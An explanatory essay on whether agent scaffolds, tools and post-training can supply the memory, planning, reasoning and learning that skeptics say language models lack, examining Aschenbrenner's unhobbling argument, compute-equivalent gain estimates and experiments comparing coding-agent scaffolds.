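# Whether scaffolding, tools and post-training can supply what skeptics say language models lack

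## What do skeptics say language models lack, and what can be added to them?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Systems built on these models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on computers, and they have improved as their makers used more data and computing power. But several prominent AI researchers hold that predicting text, at any scale, leaves out functions that people and many animals have: lasting memory, planning, deliberate reasoning, the ability to work out an unfamiliar environment, and learning from experience. People who disagree often accept much of this criticism but argue that engineers can supply each missing component (a function that skeptics say language models lack) by putting software around the model, connecting it to tools and training it further. They argue that this can be done within deep learning,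 the general method of training large neural networks. How good this reply is depends on what "missing" means, and people in this debate use the word in at least three ways.

### How a language model works

A neural network is a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a program gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with what actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that the usual amount of training text is about 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. He estimated that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read it all. A network trained this way, before any further training, is called a *base model*.

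To produce a reply, a program feeds the model some text, and the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A 500-token reply takes 500 runs. The weights stay the same, so only the text changes between runs.

That text has a maximum length. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineering article from January 2026, defines the *context window* as the largest number of tokens a model can use in one call, counting both input and output. When a user sends a second message, the software sends the entire earlier conversation with it, because the network has retained nothing. A model can still improve within a conversation by using what is in the context window, with its weights unchanged. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. For example,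 someone who pastes in three invoices in a company's house style will often get a fourth in the right style. The improvement is lost when the window is cleared. In a post about long projects, quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Larger windows postpone the problem. *Long-running Agents*, an overview by the engineer Osmani, notes that even a million-token window fills up, and that output quality falls well before it does.

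### The skeptics' list

LeCun's list of what language models lack is the best known. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he named four essential characteristics of intelligent beings: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He said that language models either lack all four or have them only in a very primitive form. He was speaking of the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 2. His slides for a Harvard lecture that month, LeCun (2024), contrast the models with a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours and a house cat that plans complex actions. AMI Labs, the company he has since co-founded, still lists nearly the same four items as its aims.

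**Lasting memory** is the most obvious thing skeptics say is missing, because a model's weights are fixed and its context window is finite. LeCun says the models "don't really have persistent memory".

LeCun says **planning** requires a *world model*, which predicts the state of the world at time *t* + 1 from its state at time *t* and an imagined action (LeCun and Manyika 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). With a world model, a system can choose a desired end state and search for a sequence of actions predicted to reach it. LeCun says "there's no search" in a pure large language model. He allows that some systems do search, by having the model produce many candidate answers and a second network rate them, but he no longer counts these as pure language models. He therefore accepts that engineers can add search. His deeper doubt is whether a system can learn a good world model from text, which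 he thinks carries too little information about the physical world.

**Deliberate reasoning** entered the discussion as "System 2", a term from psychology for slow, sequential and conscious thought. System 1 is fast, intuitive and unconscious. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, argued in a December 2019 lecture, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, that the field had succeeded mostly at System 1 tasks and that new architectures and training methods should take on reasoning and planning. A slide in *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019) labels System 1 "Current DL" and System 2 "Future DL". Bengio was calling for deep learning to be extended, and his assessment has changed with the results. By September 2025, in *The future of AI*, he saw outstanding progress in reasoning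 over the previous year, with some incoherences left, and rated planning as worse than in humans but improving exponentially.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, focuses on the ability to form **a model of an unfamiliar environment**. He defines intelligence, as quoted by ARC Prize, as "skill-acquisition efficiency", so a high score on a task is weak evidence of intelligence if the system had already seen many similar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests this ability with small games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player isn't told the rules or the aim, and has to explore, model how the game behaves, work out what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it. The score depends on how few moves this takes compared with people. The same paper argues that base models can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data,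 and that reasoning at the time of use was the first real departure from this.

**Learning from experience** matters most to Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In that branch of AI, a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to the reward that follows. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, *Richard Sutton*), Sutton argued that language models learn from records of what people did, so they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He added that they don't change when a prediction turns out wrong. Patel objected that models do notice their own mistakes while working through a mathematics problem and start again. This did not persuade Sutton, who wanted the consequences of a system's own actions to change the system during its normal operation. Much of this is usually called *continual learning*, which means lasting improvement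 from a sequence of experiences without losing what was learned before. In Patel (2025), Patel had made a related complaint from his own experience with models, that they do not get better at a job over time as a human employee would.

These five items overlap a good deal. A player in one of Chollet's games who cannot remember the last ten moves will not form a model of the game, and without a model the player cannot plan. An addition that repairs one may therefore help with several, and a weakness in one may look like a weakness in another.

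### What engineers can add

Suppose an online shop's program charges sales tax twice on discounted orders, and the owner asks a language model to fix it. With no additions, the model receives only the code the owner pastes in and writes a replacement, which may well be right. But if the second tax charge is in a file the owner did not paste, the model cannot find it or detect that the repair failed.

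A *tool* is a program that the model can call by writing a request in an agreed format, for instance to open a file, search the code or run the shop's tests. Ordinary software carries out the request and puts the result in the context window. With such tools, the model can search for every line that mentions tax, find the second charge, write a fix and run the tests on it.

The *scaffold* is the software around a model that passes these requests and results back and forth. It controls what the model sees, which tools it can call and what is kept between steps. Many engineers call it a "harness". An *agent* is a model that a scaffold runs in a loop, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each tool call and its result are added to the text that goes into the next call, and OpenAI warns that hundreds of calls in a single turn could use up the window.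 Two standard remedies are *compaction*, which replaces older parts of the record with a summary, and *retrieval*, which looks up stored text, such as the shop's coding rules, and places only the relevant pieces in the window. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, use a similar software agent as their example and point out that its base model may be unchanged even though the scaffold has changed the form in which the task reaches it.

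*Post-training*, by contrast, changes the weights. It includes all training after text prediction, such as imitation of answers written by experts and reinforcement learning. For bug repair, a developer can collect thousands of broken programs with their tests, have the model attempt each one many times, and adjust the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The tests are an example of a *verifier*, which is any program, proof checker, test or second model that judges whether an output is correct. A *chain of thought* is intermediate text that a model writes before it answers, such as "the discount function already adds tax, so the checkout page must not". *Reasoning training* is reinforcement learning that rewards chains of thought when a verifier judges their final answers correct.

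After post-training, the developer normally freezes the weights again and releases the model. The model will then repair bugs better for every customer, but it won't retain information about a particular shop from one week to the next unless a scaffold has saved a note.

### Three meanings of "missing"

Someone who says a model "lacks memory" may mean that the model does not remember things, that its weights do not support remembering, or that its architecture cannot support it. In all three cases an observer sees only that the agent forgot, but the problems need very different remedies.

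Suppose an agent could write an excellent note about Friday's work and use it well on Monday, but it runs in a chat program that deletes everything on closing. The agent has the ability to keep notes but no chance to show it. This is a *latent capability*, one that the weights already support but that the usual way of running the model does not bring out. A better scaffold can bring it out. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, gives Claude a directory of files that it can create, read and update, and that persist between sessions. Removing a constraint that keeps a model from using abilities it already has is called *unhobbling*, and a well-known argument about the pace of AI progress relies on it. Scaffold fixes can also become unnecessary. Engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context window filled, so they added resets to prevent this. Anthropic's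 *Scaling Managed Agents* cites the case as a reason to keep questioning the assumptions behind such fixes, which go stale as models improve.

An agent with a directory for its notes may still write bad ones. Patel describes a similar case, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo a hard-won optimization after compaction because the summary had left out the reason for it. If no instruction gets the model to record reasons reliably, its weights do not support the behaviour well enough, and more files will not help. Post-training might help, for example by rewarding notes that let a later session succeed.

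Telling these two cases apart requires repeated sampling. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a model that writes an adequate note only 2 percent of the time has a pass@100 of about 87 percent. When lucky guessing cannot explain a high pass@k, the result is good evidence that the weights support the behaviour to some degree. A low pass@k is weaker evidence that the weights don't support it, since a different prompt or scaffold might still produce the behaviour.

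The claim about architecture is the strongest of the three. Some of what an employee learns over six months, such as a feel for what a certain client will dislike, may be impossible to put into words. If so, neither a directory nor practice in note-taking can capture it, and the system needs an internal store that changes during use. But the obstacle may be current training methods rather than the architecture, since nothing in the arithmetic prevents a developer from retraining a model every night on the day's work. The known problem with doing so is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new training to overwrite old skills. Sutton, himself a skeptic, calls that "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026).

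Another possibility is that language models lack nothing outright. Replying to Patel, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that developers could use reinforcement learning in much the way people learn on the job, by updating a model on outside feedback and its own judgement of how its work went. He did not see developers trying this in ordinary products, and guessed that they had easier gains to pursue elsewhere. He also thought it would work less well for current models than for people, because the models judge their own performance less reliably and learn less from each example. He called the gap more quantitative than qualitative, and ordinary progress can close a gap of that kind without a new component.

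### The two positions

One side holds that the missing components can come from outside the model or from further training. Patel asked Sutton why researchers shouldn't start with a language model and let it learn from experience on top of what it already knows. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* that continual learning "can be a property of a system", so it need not happen inside the language model.

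The other side holds that even after engineers had added every named component, the model itself would still lack something, a *core deficit*. Its supporters disagree about what the deficit is. LeCun thinks it is the lack of a world model, which he says text cannot teach. Sutton thinks it is the lack of a goal and of any feedback from the world about what was right. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that it is the dependence of a model's reasoning on how well its training covered the subject, which they do not find in people. All of them expect machines to overcome the deficit eventually, and LeCun and Sutton are building neural networks meant to do so. The dispute is therefore mostly about language models and only in small part about deep learning.

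Both sides can point to the same results. Chollet and colleagues verified that a scaffold by the company Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, the second test in Chollet's series, from 31 to 54 percent without changing the model. The cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. Supporters of the first position can count this as a large gain in reasoning on new puzzles from outside software alone. But Chollet and colleagues add that such scaffolds still need a model with adequate knowledge of the domain, and that the ones they had seen were specific to one domain. People who understood that kind of puzzle had designed the loop around the model, so part of the 23-point gain may come from their knowledge.

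## What is the unhobbling argument, and where can it fail?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, made the best-known case for getting much more out of existing language models in the book-length *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Its first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, forecasts AI that can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Part of the forecast extrapolates from growth in computing power and improvements in training algorithms. The rest depends on *unhobbling*, or removing constraints on a model's existing abilities. Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4 already had the "raw smarts" for a good part of many people's jobs, but that fixable constraints kept it from using them.

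### The argument as Aschenbrenner gave it

Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine having to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Most people would fail at anything but the simplest problems, because they normally work step by step on a scratchpad. Language models also answered immediately until users began prompting them to write a chain of thought first. The answers then got much better, although the weights stayed the same. He takes this to mean that the models already had the ability.

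His list of past unhobblings also includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The remaining entries are scaffolds, tools, longer context windows and further improvements in post-training. He cites results from METR, an organization that evaluates models, to show their combined effect. Performance on a set of agent tasks rose from 5 percent for the GPT-4 base model to 20 percent for the post-trained GPT-4 at its release, and to nearly 40 percent with better post-training, tools and scaffolding.

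In his view, models were still badly hobbled in mid-2024. They had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, and mostly did not think before answering. They could not work independently on a task for a day, and they knew nothing about the user's company. He expected three advances to address these limits. A very long context window could "onboard" a model by holding the documents and conversations that make a new employee useful after a month. Models would learn to operate a computer as a person does, including email and video calls, and to think for much longer.

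Aschenbrenner put rough numbers on the last of these. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought at 100 tokens a minute. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. A 2021 study of the board game Hex found that about 16 times more computation during play could replace 10 times more computation in training. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times more thinking would be equivalent to roughly 1,000 times more training, which is roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to correct its errors, plan and search over millions of tokens of reasoning.

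The result would be a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, messages its colleagues, uses their software and spends weeks on a project alone. Aschenbrenner thought this would need a better base model than GPT-4, though possibly not a much better one. He also wrote that the error bars were large and that unhobbling might stall, in which case the models would remain expert chatbots.

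Versions of the argument predate the essay. In the 2023 discussion under *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that complex agents built on language models had added only a little value so far, but that the trend would soon make them important. He expected systems to imitate the steps of human thinking and combine them, and guessed that training whole agents end to end would add little by comparison. A commenter expected the improvement to come from the model's weights rather than the software around it, as more reinforcement learning on complicated environments led the model to absorb the work that scaffolds were then doing.

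Aschenbrenner does not set his argument out in steps, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Models hold latent capability well beyond what their ordinary use shows.
2. Identifiable constraints hide it.
3. Developers can remove those constraints cheaply.
4. What they release is general enough for a whole job, and not just for one kind of task.

He also uses "unhobbling" to cover giving models new tools, which fits the argument less well. A calculator does arithmetic that the model's weights may not support at all. If a model does better with a calculator, that shows at most a latent ability to tell when to use one.

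### Is the capability already there?

Some abilities are clearly already in the model before it is prompted. Chain-of-thought prompting involves no training, so when it works, the weights must already have supported the better answer. The benefit also tends to grow with model size, and small models gain little from solved examples in the prompt, as one would expect if prompting brings out something that training put there.

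When a model fails at a task, a defender of the unhobbling argument can always reply that the model is still hobbled in some way that nobody has fixed yet. Critics complained in 2024 that this made the comparison of GPT-4 with a "smart high schooler" impossible to refute. The reply is useful only if there are tasks that could prove it wrong.

In the June 2024 post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, the researcher Egg Syntax noted that models seemed to be improving rapidly at reasoning but failed badly at certain problems that people find fairly easy. Egg Syntax argued that if these failures came from a basic inability to reason about novel situations, and neither scale nor scaffolding could overcome it, then trend lines could not lead straight to an automated researcher. One example was a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. Researchers had made a disguised version that keeps the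 logic but replaces the usual words with unrelated ones, so that a model cannot rely on having seen similar puzzles. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that, without a solved example in the prompt, the best ordinary language model solved 376 of 600 plain puzzles and 5 of 600 disguised ones.

Four months after the first post, Egg Syntax published *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024). OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model with reasoning training, had done much better on both versions, and Egg Syntax now thought it significantly more likely that language models could reason in general. The result is strong evidence against a basic inability. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 had the ability but could not show it, because o1-preview had further training, which may have created the ability rather than made an existing one usable. This distinction hardly matters for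 forecasting what AI will do by 2027, but it matters a good deal for the claim that the intelligence was already there.

### Are these the right constraints?

Even if models have latent capability, Aschenbrenner may have misidentified what holds them back. Kannegieter (2024) makes this objection in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique in the legal and security publication Lawfare. Kannegieter argues that internet access does not make a model better at judging which tool to use, when to use it or which results to believe, and that a chain of thought helps only if the model picks the right subquestions and answers each correctly. On this view, Aschenbrenner's remedies already require the general problem-solving ability that they are supposed to unlock.

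Experiments from before the essay support both sides. Toolformer, a model trained to call several tools, had access to a translation system and did not get significantly better at translation, so access alone was not enough. But when WebGPT's developers trained GPT-3 on about 6,200 demonstrations of people using a web browser to answer questions, its answers improved substantially. That training took around 0.01 percent of the original training compute, so a model can learn some judgement about a tool from a small amount of practice. Kannegieter's objection works best against the idea that connecting a tool is enough, but Aschenbrenner did not claim this. He expected reinforcement learning to supply the missing skills.

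Kannegieter also pointed out that much of the case for unhobbling was hedged, with phrases such as "it actually seems possible that". That was fair in August 2024, but some of Kannegieter's evidence is now out of date. Kannegieter cited a best score of 43 percent on Chollet's first ARC test, against 84 percent for people, as a sign that models could not reason. Gemini 3 Pro with the Poetiq scaffold has since scored above 43 percent on the harder second test.

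The point about judgement has held up better, because removing one constraint can expose another. Once models could think at length, someone or something had to decide when they should. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users made that choice by selecting a reasoning model. GPT-5 made the choice for them. It could solve doctoral-level science problems, but according to *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, many users reported that it often chose wrongly when deciding whether to think at length.

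### Compute-equivalent gain

Testing the claim that unhobbling takes few resources requires comparing how much an addition improves a model with the resources it uses. Benchmark scores alone do not allow this comparison, since five more points on a mathematics test and five more on a reading test may be very different improvements. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures both the improvement and the resources in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The paper is almost certainly the survey that Aschenbrenner cites for gains of 5 to 30 times on many benchmarks.

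Suppose a developer trains a model with compute *C* and then adds an enhancement, such as a verifier, that raises its score on a test. Let *C′* be the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach that higher score. The *compute-equivalent gain* is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means the enhancement raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They searched published results for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, which gives a lower bound on the gain. Where they found no such pair, they assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If tenfold compute adds *b* points and the enhancement adds *g* points, then

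gain = 10^(*g*/*b*).

For example, if tenfold compute adds 10 points and a scaffold adds 7, the gain is 10^0.7, or about fivefold. In one of their own estimates, training with 200 times more compute had raised a mathematics score by 20 points, from 52 to 72 percent. Training the verifier with checks on each step of a solution, instead of only on the final answer, raised the score by 8 points, so the gain is 200^(8/20), or about eightfold.

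Most of the enhancements they studied had a gain above 5. These are some of their estimates, with training costs as a share of the original training compute:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Added training cost | Cost of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to call tools (Toolformer) | 1 (no gain) in translation; over 20 in facts and arithmetic | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Retrieval of stored text (RETRO) | Over 43 on one text-prediction test; almost none on some others | under 3.3% | up to 1.1 times |
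| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Tree-search agent (LATS) | Over 10 in programming | none | 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on human instructions and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 in following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | 0.3% | unchanged |

Very large gains need care because *b* is in the denominator of the exponent, so the gain becomes enormous when scale helps only a little. If tenfold compute added 1 point instead of 10, the same scaffold that adds 7 points would have a gain of 10^7, or ten million. Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on competition mathematics, and concluded that the straight-line assumption was probably failing. If extra compute adds nothing, *g*/*b*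 is undefined, and so is the gain.

This is a problem for the whole debate because the skeptics' central claim is that *b* is zero for certain abilities. If no amount of text prediction gives a model memory that lasts between sessions, then no amount of training compute is equivalent to a directory of notes. Davidson and colleagues saw the problem and gave no figure for agents that play Minecraft or run chemistry experiments, since a bare language model cannot do those things. They suggested comparing one agent scaffold with another instead. Compute-equivalent gain can therefore show that an enhancement saves training compute where scale also works, but it cannot show whether the enhancement has supplied a missing component.

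A related complaint in 2024 was that Aschenbrenner put unlike things on one scale by counting computing power, better algorithms and unhobbling all in "orders of magnitude". He had partly anticipated this by leaving unhobbling off his main graph and admitting that it was hard to express in units of compute, although he still judged the gains to be of roughly similar size. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) goes further and combines everything into one rate. It estimates that effective compute from initial training grows more than tenfold a year, and that post-training enhancements raise this to more than thirtyfold. The step from ten to thirty assumes that these enhancements improve models as broadly as a threefold increase in training compute would, which the estimates of Davidson and colleagues do not support.

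### Cheap for whom?

Davidson and colleagues found low training costs in nearly every case they examined, typically below 1 percent of the cost of the original training run. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise describes these enhancements as significant improvements at low cost. Training cost is the right measure for someone who wants to demonstrate an ability once.

The unhobbling argument is less obviously right for someone running an agent all day. With the LATS scaffold, the older GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 on a set of programming problems, a gain comparable to a tenfold increase in training compute. But each answer took about 80 times as much computation. By a rule of thumb that Aschenbrenner uses, a model trained with ten times the compute costs only about three times as much to run, so anyone with enough problems to solve would do better to train the larger model.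 Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, raises the same worry about newer methods for keeping agents from getting stuck. Longer thinking, repeated attempts and voting among answers all raise costs significantly, and they may not scale to agents that run continuously.

The estimates also leave out human labour. The verifier trained on individual steps of reasoning needed 800,000 human judgements. Even at five seconds each, that is more than 1,100 hours of work for an improvement in mathematics alone.

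### How general are the gains?

This premise looks like the weakest of the four. More training compute usually improves a model at almost everything, whereas many enhancements help in one area, as a calculator does with arithmetic or a solution verifier does with mathematics. Even the very large figure for InstructGPT mostly reflects that its developers trained it on what they then measured, human preference between answers. Chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting help more broadly, and Davidson and colleagues expected agent scaffolds to improve planning and error correction in many fields.

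A defender can reply that no single enhancement has to be general. An office job consists of perhaps a few dozen kinds of task, and enough narrow enhancements might cover them all. Davidson and colleagues note that a method that works in one domain often has a counterpart in another. For example, developers could train verifiers for laboratory instructions as well as for algebra. It is less certain how well the enhancements combine. If ten enhancements each had a gain of 5 and the gains multiplied fully, the combined gain would be nearly ten million, which is implausible. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them.

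Someone must also build each counterpart, which is hard in some domains. Aschenbrenner compared the future of language models with AlphaGo, which learned from human games of Go and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Kannegieter replied that most work, unlike a game of Go, doesn't end in a clear win or loss. Training can't reward good work without a verifier to identify it. The more each new domain requires building by hand, the harder it is to argue that unhobbling is both easy and general.

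### The forecasts in late 2026

Aschenbrenner predicted the remote worker by the end of 2027, so that forecast is still open. His list of what hobbled models in 2024 is easier to judge.

The ability to think before answering arrived first and most fully. OpenAI released o1-preview three months after the essay, and reasoning training does roughly what he had suggested reinforcement learning might do. Christiano's commenter predicted this better, since much of the gain came from changing the weights rather than from composing human-like steps in outside software.

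Models then began to take on long tasks and use computers, most visibly in programming, with agents such as Codex and Claude Code. But programming is a favourable case because nearly all of the work is text and tests can check the results. The worker described in the essay also attends video calls and moves between all of a company's applications.

Memory and personalization are only partly in place. ChatGPT has a form of memory and Claude can keep notes, but in both cases the scaffold, rather than the model, stores the information. Aschenbrenner had in mind onboarding models through a very long context window, but that has not been enough on its own. Million-token windows existed when he wrote, and engineers have still had to add compaction, retrieval and files.

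Aschenbrenner saw part of the problem. He notes in a footnote to his essay that people turn what they have just read into lasting skill through practice, and that models had no equivalent way to move what they learn in context into their weights. When Greenblatt replied to Patel, he saw no sign of one in ordinary products. The new employee in Aschenbrenner's example becomes useful after a month partly by reading the company's documents, which a scaffold can supply, and partly by getting better at the job, which Patel found missing in models.

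## How does an agent scaffold work, and how much does it add?

Much of the unhobbling since 2024 has come through scaffolds, which vary widely in size. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues examined the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, takes about 100 lines of Python and gives the model a single tool, a command line. Claude Code has 43 tools but runs the same basic loop.

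### One turn of the loop

Suppose an agent is looking for the online shop's second sales-tax charge. The scaffold begins each turn by assembling the text the model will receive: standing instructions, tool descriptions, the owner's request and a record of what the agent has done so far. It resends the instructions and tool descriptions at every step. These alone take up about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent and 16,600 in Claude Code, according to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026).

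The model replies with a few words of reasoning and a tool call, such as a search for "tax" in every file. The scaffold checks that the agent has permission, runs the search, adds the result to the record and trims the record if it is too long. Then it calls the model again. The loop stops when the model reports that it has finished, or when the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

Most of what a larger scaffold adds also works through this loop. A *task list* is a tool for writing down steps and ticking them off. The scaffold keeps putting the current list back into the context window, so the model can still follow the plan after hundreds of search results. A *subagent* is a separate run of a model that starts with an empty record and usually has fewer tools. The main agent gives it a job, such as finding every place where the shop calculates a price, and receives a short report,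 so the files the subagent read never enter the main agent's window. A *skill file* contains instructions for one kind of work, such as diagnosing a failed build. The scaffold puts only a short description of the file in the context window until the model loads the rest.

Compaction is the riskiest of these additions because a summary can leave out something the agent still needs, as happened when Claude Code, working for Patel, undid the optimization. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that no error message appears when this happens, and the agent goes on working from a false picture of its task.

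### From ReAct to SWE-agent

The loop goes back to ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between a thought, an action and an observation. The model can change its next thought in response to an unexpected observation, which it couldn't do if it had to finish reasoning before acting.

AutoGPT, which popularized the idea in the spring of 2023, ran GPT-4 in a loop on whatever goal the user typed in. Many users found that it repeated itself, lost track of the goal and ran up a bill. A year later, *CORE-Bench* (2024) tested whether agents could reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code. On the hardest level, GPT-4o solved 6.7 percent of tasks in AutoGPT, a general scaffold, and 21.5 percent in CORE-Agent, a scaffold adapted to this benchmark. Even GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and weaker model, solved 16.3 percent in CORE-Agent, more than GPT-4o did in AutoGPT. The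 test had only 45 papers, and AutoGPT's score comes from a single run, but the gap between three solved tasks and nearly ten is large.

SWE-agent, from 2024, gave a language model file viewers and editors designed for it, much as other software is designed for people, and the same model then repaired many more bugs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) gives a sense of how much scaffolds of this period added. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of bug reports from real software projects, GPT-4 solved 2.7 percent with an early retrieval-based setup and 28.3 percent with CodeR, a later scaffold that divides the work among several agents.

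Most later studies compare a simple loop with an elaborate one, so a finding of no difference doesn't show how much a loop adds over having none.

### A minimal scaffold against a full product

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, began with public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports with tests that a correct repair must pass. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scaffold mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8 percent, and OpenHands, a more elaborate scaffold, solved 13.6 points more. With the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent rose to 64.9 percent and OpenHands' lead fell to 5.5 points. The lead of a third scaffold, SWE-agent, fell from 9.6 to 4.1 points. These figures come from a leaderboard, not a controlled experiment, and cover only two models.

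Hu and colleagues then ran their own experiments with ten models, five from Qwen and five from DeepSeek. They put each model into both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full product with file tools, subagents and compaction. They used three benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro contains harder bug repairs. In ProgramBench, the agent receives a working program without its source code and must write a new one that behaves the same way. GitTaskBench sets varied practical jobs that require the agent to use existing code.

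On 300 of the bug repairs, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. But among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to the strongest, which scored 34.3 percent in OpenCode and 33.7 in mini-SWE-agent.

The other two benchmarks showed the opposite pattern, with only strong models doing better in OpenCode than in the minimal scaffold. On ProgramBench, only the newest model in each family gained consistently. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks, since repairing a bug follows a fairly fixed routine and changes a few functions, while rebuilding a program can take tens of thousands of lines. They add that developers may have trained recent models specifically on bug repair, in which case those models would need less help with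 it.

### Which parts help

To find out where the gains came from, Hu and colleagues added five components to mini-SWE-agent, first one at a time and then all together. They tested each version on all 200 ProgramBench tasks with the strongest model of each family.

| Scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent alone | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| + tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
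| + task list | small gain | small gain |
| + skill files | small gain | larger gain |
| + subagents for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| + general software subagents | loss | loss |
| + compaction | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All components together | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| Claude Code, for comparison | +9.5 | +7.6 |

The two kinds of subagent differ mainly in how much their designers knew about the task. The general ones had roles such as requirements analysis and architecture design. The specific ones studied the original program's behaviour, compared the old and new programs' results on the same inputs, and reviewed the work before submission, which is more or less the right method for rebuilding a program from its behaviour. The general subagents also increased tool calls, by 51 percent with Qwen and 83 percent with DeepSeek, but scores fell. So the gain from the specific subagents came from directing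 the agent's effort well rather than adding more. Some of the credit belongs to the people who worked out the method, as with the Poetiq scaffold on ARC-AGI-2.

The same holds in single runs. When rebuilding the program jq, the agent in the minimal scaffold tried out the original 133 times, and its version passed 25 percent of the tests. With all the components, it tried the original 43 times and passed 68 percent. For another program, the agent in the minimal scaffold tried the original only 3 times before writing its version, which passed 62 percent of the tests. With the full scaffold, it tried the original 45 times and passed 75 percent.

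Compaction cut the text sent to the models by 54 and 77 percent, but it removed details that the agents still needed. The agents also stopped much sooner, with DeepSeek's average run falling from 142 steps to 54, so some of the loss may come from stopping early. The result is not a general case against compaction. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that managing the record matters most when the context window is small. An agent that would otherwise run out of room gains much more from a summary than one that can keep the whole record.

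The task list is the component closest to what skeptics mean by planning, and it added little. But the list only stores a plan the model has already made. Unlike an external planner, it can't search for a better one.

### Changing the scaffold, or just running it again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may fix a bug in one run and fail in the next. Most comparisons of scaffolds ignore this. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs exactly. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, an exact repeat changed the outcome of a median of 13 percent of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13 percent, while switching models changed 26 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the seven, solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

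There were exceptions. On a larger set of 445 tasks with the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, probably because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a reply reached the maximum length. But with a DeepSeek model on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. One model also cost three to four times as much to run in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in solved tasks.

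METR found much the same using its *time horizon*, which measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these products with METR's own simpler scaffolds. When METR resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7 percent of samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5 percent with GPT-5. METR notes that both products are meant for work with a human user, and its tests have none.

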